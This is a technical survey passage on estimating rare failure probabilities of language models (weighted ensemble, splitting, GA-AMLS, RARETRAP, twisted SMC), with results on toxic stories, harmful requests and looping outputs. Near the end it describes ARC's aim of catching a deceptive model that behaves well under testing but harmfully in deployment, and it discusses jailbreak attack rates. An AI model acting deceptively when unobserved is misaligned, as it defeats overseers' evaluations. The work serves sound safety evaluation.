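Suppose an algorithm puts 500 partial answers, or walkers, on each route and lets the model finish them. Each walker's weight is its share of the total probability. On route A, each has a weight of 0.001/500, or 0.000002. About 50 of them turn harmful and together contribute 0.0001 to the estimate, with an error of about 13%. On route B, each walker has a weight of about 0.002, and the chance that any of the 500 turns harmful is 4.9%.

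In about 95% of runs, therefore, no walker on route B turns harmful, and the estimate is roughly 0.0001, half the true value. In nearly all the others, one walker does, which adds 0.002 and makes the estimate about ten times the true value. The average over many runs is correct.

The variance is the same as that of 1,000 direct samples, so the 500 walkers on route A did nothing to reduce it. But the result looks much more trustworthy, because the weighted walkers find about 50 failures every time. Direct sampling would find none 82% of the time, and the tester could then tell that the sample was too small. Even with ten runs, there is a 61% chance that no walker on route B turns harmful, and it takes about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one that does.

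Now suppose the algorithm counts only the failures on route A, perhaps because those on route B never reach the top level. The estimate is then half the true value on average, and averaging more runs reduces its variance but not its bias. With only a few runs, a tester usually can't tell this case from the unbiased one.

Rare, very high estimates also make it hard to compare methods, because a small number of trial runs can miss them and make the variance look too small. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how many orders of magnitude separate the estimate from the truth in 95% of repeated runs. This describes a typical run better than the variance does, but in the example it would exclude the 4.9% of runs that find route B.

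### Weighted ensemble

Weighted ensemble keeps walkers with unequal weights, as in the two-route example. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied it to text:

1. Start N walkers, each an empty response to the same prompt with weight 1/N.
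2. Let the language model extend every walker up to the next checkpoint, a fixed number of tokens later. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the walkers into bins, so that each bin holds responses with similar prospects of ending in failure.
4. Divide the N places in the next population among the occupied bins, giving each at least one. Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number.
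5. Fill the n places in each bin by drawing from its walkers at random, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Each copy gets a weight of W/n, where W is the bin's total weight.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the responses are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

For example, suppose there are 100 walkers, of which 98 are writing bland stories and two are writing about a fight. If each group is a bin, the next population has 50 walkers in each. Each bland story then has a weight of 0.0196, and each fight story has a weight of 0.0004. Half the computation goes to continuing the fight stories, but the two groups' total weights are still 0.98 and 0.02.

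Multilevel splitting discards samples that score below the current level. Weighted ensemble keeps some walkers in every occupied bin, so it can still count a failure that begins with low-scoring text, such as a bland story. The bins also don't need an order, so they can be defined by several quantities instead of a single score.

### Why the bins cannot cause bias

Let ψ be the committor for text, the probability that a partial response will end in failure if the model finishes it normally. The proof uses the sum of every walker's weight multiplied by its ψ. At the start, every response is empty and has ψ = p, so the sum is p. At the end, ψ is 1 for failures and 0 for all other responses, so the sum is the estimate. The proof shows that no step changes this sum on average.

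When the model writes more text, ψ may rise or fall, but its average stays the same, because the model is sampling from its own distribution. When the algorithm fills a bin's n places, a walker with weight w fills each of them with probability w/W. Its copies therefore have an expected total weight of

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w

so the sum again stays the same on average.

The bins and the number of places cancel out of this calculation, so the estimate is unbiased for any number of walkers and any way of binning them. This holds even for bins chosen during the run, provided the choice uses only what has happened so far. Liu and colleagues credit the general result, which doesn't require the process to be Markov, to a 2010 paper by Bin Zhang, David Jasnow and Daniel Zuckerman.

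### What makes a good set of bins

The bins do affect the variance. For a large number of walkers, Liu and colleagues show that it is σ²/N, with

σ² = U₀ + Σₖ Σ_b π_b² H_b / α_b

The sums run over the checkpoints k and the bins b at each checkpoint. π_b is the probability that an ordinary response is in the bin, and α_b is the fraction of walkers that the algorithm puts in it. H_b is the variance of ψ at the next checkpoint among ordinary responses in the bin. U₀ comes from the first stretch of text, before any binning. Direct sampling has p(1 − p) in place of σ², so the efficiency gain is p(1 − p)/σ².

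A bin adds a lot of variance if it has a high probability, few walkers and responses with very different values of ψ. Good bins therefore group responses with similar values, but the algorithm doesn't need those values as input.

The best allocation puts walkers in each bin in proportion to π_b√H_b. In the two-route example, this puts 97% of the walkers on route B, where the score is flat. Compared with 500 walkers on each route, this allocation reduces the variance by only about half, whereas putting 990 on route A and ten on route B would make it 50 times larger. Weighted ensemble can therefore do much worse than direct sampling, and the bound of twice the direct variance that holds for adaptive splitting doesn't apply to it.

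Responses within a smaller bin are more similar, and with the best allocation of walkers, dividing bins further never increases the variance. But that allocation depends on H_b, which is unknown in practice. If every bin gets the same number of walkers, dividing the bins further may take walkers away from where they are needed.

The formula assumes bins fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues got their best results with bins that a clustering algorithm created during the run, so they treat the formula as an approximation in those cases. The proof of unbiasedness doesn't require fixed bins.

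### Comparing scores on a rare toxic story

Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of bins on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The prompt was about a girl who finds an old cabinet in the living room, and they counted a story as a failure if a toxicity classifier scored it above a threshold. About a million direct samples produced 13 toxic stories, which gives a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 28%.

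The simplest option was to bin the partial stories by their toxicity scores. But the classifier measures how toxic a text already is, which after a few words is a poor predictor of how toxic the story will become. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried binning by the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They clustered stories with similar representations into bins early on, then switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint.

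Each run had 14,336 walkers. The table shows results from 40 repeats.

| Bins | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Efficiency gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then toxicity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 with final layer, latest token, then toxicity | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.02 |
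| Layer 4, average over tokens, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |

Random bins did worse than direct sampling because each round of copying and deleting stories added noise without favoring the promising ones. They estimated zero 91% of the time, while direct sampling with the same number of stories would do so about 84% of the time.

The toxicity score shows the same problem as the two-route example. With this score, 97% of the final stories were toxic and only 6% of runs gave an estimate of zero, but the variance was more than twice that of direct sampling. A run can produce many failures and still give an inaccurate estimate if it seldom finds the failures that account for most of the probability.

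Using internal representations fixed this, but the gain was modest. Even with the best bins, the estimate from a single run had a standard deviation 1.6 times the true probability, and the average of all 40 runs still had a relative error of about 25%. The averages in the table are therefore all compatible with the reference, and the bins differ mainly in the spread of their estimates. Liu and colleagues selected these versions from a larger set of tests, so the 2.16 may be partly due to luck.

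They also compared weighted ensemble with two methods that learn to steer the model toward failures: Angell and colleagues' importance sampling, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to predict from a partial text whether the failure will follow. Applying the same formula to their results gives gains of about 0.6 for importance sampling and 0.5 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, before counting training.

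### Harmful requests and changed definitions

The next test used harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with the benchmark's evaluator as the judge. Each method ran five times with 1,024 samples per run, and the reference came from 10,000 direct samples. The table shows the average estimates for three requests to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Type of request | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble, judge's score only | Weighted ensemble, representations first |
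|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 1.77% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 2.06% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.31% |

Weighted ensemble with internal representations came closest every time. All four methods underestimated the rates of the two more common failures, as expected from estimates that are right on average but usually low. However, five runs are too few to rule out true bias.

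These failures are also common enough to measure directly. With 1,024 direct samples, the relative error would be about 19% for disinformation and 16% for hate. The runs with internal representations were no better, varying by about 20% for both. For illegal goods, those runs varied by 27%, compared with about 62% for direct sampling. This suggests the method starts to help as failures become rarer, but the evidence comes from only one request.

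Weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the run. Liu and colleagues ran each method on another story prompt with a toxicity threshold of 5, then used the same samples to estimate the probability of exceeding lower thresholds. Estimates from both steering methods were within 8% of the reference at the original threshold, but about 60% too low at a threshold of 3, where failures were almost seven times as common. At that lower threshold, weighted ensemble's estimates were 14% too high with the toxicity score alone and 1–2% off with internal representations.

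The steering methods had learned to produce stories that scored above 5, so they seldom produced the milder ones that now counted as failures. An ideal proposal for the old definition would never produce these milder stories, so the reused estimate would be biased. A real proposal may occasionally produce them, with very large weights, in which case the estimate is right on average but usually too low.

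Weighted ensemble can reuse its samples when the definition of failure changes, because it draws every word from the original model and keeps the bland stories in the population. The reused estimates are unbiased for any new definition, but they may be very noisy if the new failures have little to do with the old score, since the old bins would then be close to random.

Companies often don't provide access to their models' internal representations. Liu and colleagues suggest binning by a separate model's representation of the text instead, but they didn't test this.

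### When failure is a yes-or-no event

All these tests used a judge that gives a graded score. Yang and colleagues point out that many failures of language models have no natural scale. For example, an agent either issues a combination of commands that deletes important data or it doesn't. If the score is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, all the runs that haven't failed tie, and splitting can't select the ones closer to failure.

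The committor would give useful intermediate values, but Yang and colleagues argue that computing it is as hard as the original problem. The committor of a partial text is the average of its values after every possible next token, and each of those values depends in turn on all the tokens that could follow. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. The committor of the empty text is the failure probability p, so computing it would already solve the original problem. Learning the committor from examples is also difficult, because ordinary runs produce only about one failure per 1/p attempts.

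In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) similarly object that most behaviors of interest are yes-or-no and that an intermediate signal has to be carefully designed for each one. Their benchmark therefore provides only yes-or-no labels and excludes methods that need a continuous score.

A useful score can be much cruder than the committor. For splitting, it only has to rank runs by how likely they are to end in failure, and for weighted ensemble it only has to group similar runs. Multiplying the committor by a thousand everywhere, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged.

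A yes-or-no test can decide which runs count as failures while a separate score guides the search, and the estimate remains unbiased. Yang and colleagues do something similar in their own method, which uses a smooth substitute for the event to train a proposal. Their argument is therefore strongest against methods that use one score both to define failure and to guide the search.

Many yes-or-no failures have visible steps leading up to them. Before an agent deletes a database, it may have to find the database, obtain permission to change it and write the command. Even when the failure is a single offensive word, the model computes that word's probability at every position, and the probability can rise well before the word appears.

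But none of this guarantees that a good score exists for a given failure, or that anyone will find it. For toxic stories, using toxicity as the score did worse than direct sampling, though it had seemed the obvious choice. The best score in that experiment about doubled efficiency, and that failure already had a graded measure. For a sudden failure with no known warning signs, the objection still holds, and splitting has little advantage over direct sampling.

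### Checking a score

A good first test of a score function is to replay known failures, which can come from red-teaming, a weaker version of the system or an easier version of the task. The tester records how early each failure's score begins to rise, as Warner and colleagues did for the warning signs in truck collisions. Every failure should end at the top level. If some jump there from a low score, splitting will find others like them only by luck. Known failures are rarely a representative sample, so passing this test doesn't show that the score works for other failures.

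For trajectories, one can also test directly whether runs with the same score are equally likely to reach the next level. The tester saves 50 states at one level and continues each 100 times with fresh randomness. If about 10% of all the continuations reach the next level, chance alone would make the rates for individual states vary by about three percentage points. If some states reach it 40% of the time and others 1%, the score leaves out something important. What the successful states have in common may show what it is.

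Bréhier and Lelièvre compare the variance measured over repeated runs with the ideal variance, p² ln(1/p)/n, to see how far a score is from the committor. With n = 1,000 particles and p = 10⁻⁶, the ideal relative standard deviation is 12%. If the measured one is 60%, the variance is 26 times the ideal.

The tester should also repeat the estimate with a very different score, because a small spread between runs doesn't show that a score is good. If both estimates are unbiased but disagree, the higher one is usually closer to the truth, because a score that misses a route to failure usually gives an estimate that is too low.

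A finished weighted ensemble run can be used to evaluate its own bins. Dividing the total weight of a walker's failed descendants by the walker's own weight gives an estimate of ψ for that walker at any checkpoint. Liu and colleagues use these values to estimate how much variance each checkpoint contributes. In 95% of runs of the two-route example, however, no walker on route B turns harmful, so this method would wrongly estimate the variance there as zero.

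The weights of the walkers that didn't fail are more informative. In a typical run of that example, the estimate is 0.0001, but each of the 500 walkers on route B has a weight of 0.002, so a single failure among them would have made the estimate 21 times higher. If 500 independent walkers produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.6% on the failure probability for route B. The total could therefore be as high as about 0.006, 60 times the estimate.

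## Rare prompts: splitting over a language model's inputs

The toxic-story experiment used a fixed prompt and sampled the model's words at random. We can instead draw the prompt at random and use greedy decoding, so that the prompt determines the answer. This is the same problem as estimating how often a classifier fails on noisy images, except that the input is text.

### Why moves that work on images fail on text

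On images, a Markov chain move can shift every pixel slightly, which usually changes the score only slightly. Text has no equivalent, because even the smallest change to a prompt replaces a whole token, which can change the score a lot.

Replacing tokens is still a valid Markov chain move. If the reference distribution draws each token independently, the algorithm can redraw one token from its usual distribution and keep the new prompt if it scores above the level. But this works badly when the score depends on combinations of tokens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that favors some output only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. Once the level requires a match, single replacements can't turn a prompt ending in "red red" into one ending in "blue blue", because the algorithm rejects the intermediate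 prompt ending in "red blue".

Two methods from 2026 move the particles through a continuous space instead. GA-AMLS uses the model's internal activations, and RARETRAP uses a space of random numbers that it builds prompts from.

### A benchmark of rare next tokens

Wu and Hilton's paper, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also introduced a benchmark for estimating how often a model's most probable next token is a chosen target, such as a particular word. The prompts come from eight reference distributions, each of which draws most of a prompt's 21 to 34 tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another produces English words in random order, and another produces a string of capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:".

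The models are small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² prompts, about 4.3 billion, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls per target. With that budget, direct sampling would produce fewer than one occurrence, on average, of even the most common target.

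Two of their methods use importance sampling. ITGIS raises the probability of prompt tokens that tend to increase the target's logit, judging each position separately. The second, MHIS, samples whole prompts x from

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(M(x)/T)

where p is the reference distribution, M(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly q favors high logits. MHIS walks through this distribution by replacing one token at a time, with the gradient suggesting replacements. Wu and Hilton adapted these moves from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks.

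Their other two methods estimate the probability without searching for a prompt that produces the target. The simpler one, GLD, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and calculates the probability from its tail. QLD records the model's activations on n prompts and splits each into a part a along one chosen direction and a remainder b. If a and b are independent, any a can be combined with any b, so n activations yield n² combinations. About 65,000 model calls then give about 4.3 billion artificial samples, and QLD counts how many produce the target.

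In Wu and Hilton's tests, both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. They still consider methods like QLD promising, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering prompt. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. ARC notes that adaptive splitting could be adapted to the benchmark, but it would also have to search for triggering prompts.

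### Splitting on activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, avoids that search by running splitting on the activations. The method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), uses the 512 numbers that the last layer passes on to the calculation of the logits:

1. Run the model on 65,536 prompts from the reference distribution and save the activations.
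2. Whiten them, which means shifting, rescaling and mixing the coordinates so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Start with 2,000 of the whitened activations as particles.
4. Score each particle by the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token.
5. Run adaptive splitting on these scores, keeping the top 40% at each level and then applying 900 Markov chain moves to every particle, until the level reaches zero, where the target becomes the model's choice.

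A few raw coordinates vary far more than the rest, so without whitening, a step that suits one would be much too large or too small for another. The score is almost the same as the one Webb and colleagues used for images.

The moves in step 5 have to preserve the reference distribution, but nobody has a formula for how random prompts distribute a model's activations. Parulekar and Liu use an approximation, which they call the prior. It treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent, each following a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom:

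π(u) ∝ ∏ⱼ (1 + uⱼ²/5)⁻³

This distribution resembles a bell curve with heavier tails. A coordinate exceeds 5 about twice in a thousand draws, compared with three times in ten million for a standard normal.

The moves are Langevin moves:

u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ

where h is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. In Tit and colleagues' work on classifiers, the gradient also guided particles toward failure. Here it comes only from the prior, so it pulls particles back toward typical activations, and the levels alone drive them toward the target. The pull on a coordinate at u is 6u/(5 + u²), which is no stronger at 5 than at 1. With a Gaussian prior it would be five times as strong.

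GA-AMLS needs about 23 levels and 40 million moves to estimate a token probability of 10⁻⁹. Each move requires only the last step of the model's calculation, but GA-AMLS still takes three to seven times as long per token as the importance sampling methods and 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

GA-AMLS also has to start again for every target, whereas direct sampling counts all the tokens at once. Parulekar and Liu's figures imply that GA-AMLS takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per target, and that running 2³² prompts through the two-layer model takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸. GA-AMLS therefore takes about 1/500 as much arithmetic as direct sampling for one target, and about half as much for 256 targets.

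### How the loss function changes the ranking

To compare estimates, one needs a measure of how bad each error is. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, and it penalizes underestimates much more than overestimates. It is infinite when the estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve that turned zeros into small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu object that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which no one would have in practice.

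They propose a family of losses that stays finite at zero:

p^(α−2) ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small number ε caps the penalty for a zero, and α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. Without ε, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes an overestimate and an underestimate equally if they are off by the same factor.

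| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |

The next table shows the average losses on the benchmark, over all eight distributions.

| Model | α | GA-AMLS | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1.5 | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
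| Two layers | 1.5 | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
| Four layers | 1.5 | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |
| One layer | 2 | 670 | 8 | 84,000 | 312,000 |
| Two layers | 2 | 20,500 | 2,000 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| Four layers | 2 | 4,500 | 860 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

With the symmetric loss, GA-AMLS performs best on two models and roughly ties on the third. When the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, QLD performs best on all three because it tends to overestimate.

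Neither method is accurate. In the one-layer model, GA-AMLS's symmetric loss was 17, the same as if every estimate were off by a factor of about 110. QLD's was 67, which corresponds to a factor of about 1,300. With α = 2, QLD's loss on most distributions in that model was around 5, the same as for an estimate 400 times too high.

Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing a system for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates, but QLD doesn't give a dependable upper bound. With α = 2, an overestimate for tokens this rare can't produce a loss above 20, because a probability can't exceed 1. QLD's average loss on the hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model was about 14,600, so some of its estimates must have been far too low.

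The importance sampling methods came last in every row, although they had beaten QLD in the original tests. They often found no triggering prompt and returned zero, and this time no fitted curve replaced the zeros. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results. The size of the importance sampling losses depends heavily on ε. With the ε they chose, an estimate of zero for a token with probability 10⁻⁷ gives a symmetric loss of about 330, and a larger ε would reduce that loss.

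The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 2³² prompts, which gives a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently under the symmetric loss. GA-AMLS has its greatest advantage on the rarest tokens. In the two-layer model, GA-AMLS had a loss of 18 and QLD a loss of 108 on tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times, but on tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, GA-AMLS had a loss of 89 and QLD a loss of 15.

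### When the fitted prior is wrong

Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on each of 264 targets, and the typical spread between runs was at most a factor of about 1.3. But the errors varied much more between tokens, by factors of 5 to more than 1,000 depending on the model and distribution. Averaging more runs would therefore hardly reduce the errors.

These errors probably come from the prior, a Student-t approximation to the true distribution of activations. Splitting estimates the target's probability under the distribution that its moves preserve, which here is the approximation. Only the first level's fraction refers to the true distribution, because the starting particles are real activations. If the approximation gives too little probability to the region where the target occurs, the estimate will be too low however well the particles move.

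Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 targets from each of three distributions, using the two-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. On the hexadecimal prompts, no estimates were this low with three degrees of freedom, which gives very heavy tails. The share was 8% with the usual five degrees of freedom, 50% with ten and 92% with a Gaussian prior. The choice of prior made little difference on the other two distributions. The scores became uncorrelated within about 13 moves, far fewer than the 900 at each level, so slow-moving particles probably didn't cause the low estimates.

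Assuming the coordinates are independent causes similar errors. Suppose the target wins only when two coordinates both exceed 5. The prior gives this a probability of about 4 in a million. If the two always rise together in real activations, the true probability is about 2 in a thousand, 500 times as high. Replacing the independent prior with one in which all the coordinates tend to be extreme together reduced the 8% to zero, though only one of the 12 targets changed.

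Some activations that the particles reach may not correspond to any prompt. An unusual prompt could also produce activations unlike any of the 65,536 used to fit the prior, and the prior would then not give a reliable estimate of how often such activations occur. With classifiers, a positive estimate came with mislabeled images that anyone could check. A GA-AMLS run ends with lists of 512 numbers instead of prompts, so Parulekar and Liu advise checking its estimates against real inputs.

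### Building prompts from random numbers

RARETRAP needs no access to the inside of the model it tests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start each prompt with a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers. A second language model, the surrogate, helps turn z into text. Every language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding, and RARETRAP uses the surrogate's embeddings as a map of possible tokens. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, it computes a point

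e_ℓ(z) = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of the surrogate's embeddings, so the points spread out in the directions in which the embeddings themselves vary. Q places the 200 numbers in the larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a rotation that differs for each position ℓ, so that the same z gives different tokens along the prompt. RARETRAP draws Q and the rotations at random once and then keeps them fixed.

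The formula makes the input a Gaussian vector z, so standard subset simulation applies, with Au and Beck's component-wise moves and one model query per move. But the prompt still changes in jumps, so a small change in z may replace several tokens or none.

Eshra and colleagues study two behaviors that waste computing resources. One is answering at great length, which they score by the number of tokens, with failure at 20,000. The other is repetition, with the score

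1 − D₂ D₃ D₄

where Dₙ is the fraction of n-token sequences in the answer that are distinct. If only a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, just above the failure threshold of 0.99.

RARETRAP uses more queries when failures are rarer. It first tries 200 prompts and, if at least 20 cause a failure, reports the fraction that did and stops. Otherwise, it extends the sample to 1,000 and adds 900 queries for each further level. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), it stopped after 200 queries, so those estimates came from ordinary direct sampling. The other tests took 1,900 to 3,700 queries.

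### Results on twelve models

The table gives estimated failure probabilities for the ten open-weight models. Each model was tested on prompts built with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate and on prompts built with a second surrogate. The second surrogate was the tested model itself for the first eight models and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for the last two.

| Model | Long answers, Qwen3-0.6B | Long answers, other surrogate | Repetition, Qwen3-0.6B | Repetition, other surrogate |
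|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% | 6.4% | 48.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 0.93% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.041% |
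| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.088% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

Eshra and colleagues also tested two commercial models for long answers, using Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. The estimate for GPT-5.4 was 1.3%. In nearly all of its failures, hidden reasoning used up the token limit, so the user would have received no visible text. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate was 0.034% at high reasoning effort, and 0.023% at medium effort with a lower threshold of 6,000 tokens. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, which helped keep this figure low. Both models used their default random sampling, so the estimates also average over randomness in their outputs.

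Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four of the open-weight tests. The average of five RARETRAP runs fell within direct sampling's 95% confidence interval in all four. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures.

Most of the failures in the table are common enough that splitting offers little advantage. RARETRAP used 2,800 queries to estimate Nemotron-Nano's failure rate of 0.93%. The same number of direct samples would give a relative error of about 20%, compared with 13% for ideal splitting. The advantage is clearer for Qwen3-14B, whose failure rate is 0.041%. With 3,700 queries, direct sampling would find only 1.5 failures on average and have a relative error of about 80%, compared with 17% for ideal splitting.

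Other results also suggest that the real errors are larger than ideal. Raising the threshold for long answers can only lower the true probability. But when Eshra and colleagues raised it from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens for Nemotron-Nano, the estimate rose from 0.93% to 1.5%. For Qwen3-14B, a threshold of 32,768 raised the estimate from 0.39% to 0.76%. Correlated chains could explain these increases, as could a new random draw of Q and the rotations, which would change the distribution of prompts.

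Ties are another source of error, as with the trajectories discussed earlier. Different values of z can produce the same prompt, and different answers can have the same length. RARETRAP doesn't correct for ties. In one test of Qwen3-14B with 100 random numbers instead of 200, two successive levels had the same threshold of 275 tokens, and Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for that test.

### What the probability refers to

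The prompts in these tests are mostly meaningless strings of characters from several writing systems. Some models generate text saying that they are confused or stuck, or that they should ask what the user wants, and then continue until they reach the limit. Phi-4-reasoning fails on every such prompt, but it may still fail rarely in ordinary use. If one real prompt in a million looked like this, such prompts would add only 10⁻⁶ to its overall failure rate. The tests don't measure how often models fail on other prompts.

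Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often failures happen in deployment. This description is reasonable, but the figures depend heavily on the choice of reference. Mistral produces long answers about ten times as often as Nemotron-Nano when both are given prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, but Nemotron-Nano produces them almost 30 times as often as Mistral when each is given prompts built from its own embeddings. Lengthening the prompts from 40 to 80 tokens raised Qwen3-14B's repetition estimate from 0.041% to 1.2% with its own embeddings. Switching to a simpler formula that ignored the shape of the embedding space cut Nemotron-Nano's median answer from the 20,003-token cap to 592 tokens.

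The figures are most useful for comparing results on the same prompt distribution, such as those for a model before and after an attempted repair. Even then, a lower failure rate on gibberish may not carry over to real questions.

A failure probability is easier to interpret when the sampled prompts are meaningful. Kim and colleagues sample versions of mathematics problems from templates, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ means that the model gets one version in 100,000 wrong. They learn which versions the model is likely to get wrong and sample those more often, which took up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. But real users may not ask every version equally often.

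Wang and colleagues try to represent a population of users by assuming that a fraction η run an automated jailbreak attack and that everyone else contributes almost nothing to the failure rate. The overall rate is then η times the attack's success rate. With success rates of 5% to 25% and η = 10⁻³, it is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. If only one user in 10,000 attacks the model, the rate is ten times lower. Because they treat η as a setting to vary, their result shows how the failure rate depends on the share of attackers but doesn't estimate that share.

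The type of attack matters too. Their splitting algorithm estimates how often a score passes a threshold, and they use labeled examples to convert this frequency to a jailbreak rate. When they fitted the conversion on one type of attack and applied it to another, the error was about 42%. Refitting it with examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

ARC suggests a different use for a reference distribution, which is to catch a deceptive model that might behave well whenever it recognises a test and cause harm only in real use. ARC suggests choosing a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could meet at least a tiny probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The probabilities could be extremely small. If the tokens of a 30-token prompt are drawn uniformly from the benchmark models' vocabulary of 48,262, each possible prompt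 has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. A single dangerous prompt would add only that much to the estimate, even if people typed it often.

Random search would never find such a prompt, so ARC is interested in estimates that don't need an example. GA-AMLS and QLD are early attempts at this, but both depend on assumptions about parts of the activation space that few or no sampled prompts have reached. Even for probabilities no smaller than 10⁻⁹, the assumed shape of the tails determined whether many GA-AMLS estimates on the hexadecimal prompts were at least 1,000 times too low.

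## Rare completions: splitting while a language model writes

With a fixed prompt, all the randomness comes from the tokens the model draws. Branching is easy because the next token's distribution depends only on the text so far, so saving a partial answer is enough to continue from it many times. Deciding which partial answers to copy is harder. Weighted ensemble sorts them into bins, and another approach trains a network to predict which ones will fail.

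### Sequential Monte Carlo over partial texts

When applied to text, each round of sequential Monte Carlo extends every partial answer by one or more tokens, weights the answers by how promising they are, and resamples them. As before, the final distribution is the model's own distribution restricted to answers that fail. But we usually can't tell whether an answer fails until it ends. *Twist, Don't Tilt*, a 2026 paper on a different kind of text generator, points out that standard sequential Monte Carlo then has no guidance at the intermediate steps. All the weights stay equal until the last token, when resampling is too late to help, so the method reduces to direct sampling.

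A twist function supplies the missing guidance. It gives each partial answer a number that estimates its chance of ending in failure. Statisticians had used twists for other problems, and Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans and colleagues developed a way to learn them for language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). They want the population at each step to look like the beginnings of texts that go on to fail. Among failing texts, a beginning s appears in proportion to

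p(s) × P(failure | s)

so the ideal twist is the committor.

### How the twist enters the estimate

*Foresight* (2026), which uses twists to estimate rare events outside language models, sets out the calculation. The twist ψ is 1 at the start, and at the end it is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else. If the model extends a text from s to s′ between two checkpoints, the weight is

u = ψ(s′)/ψ(s)

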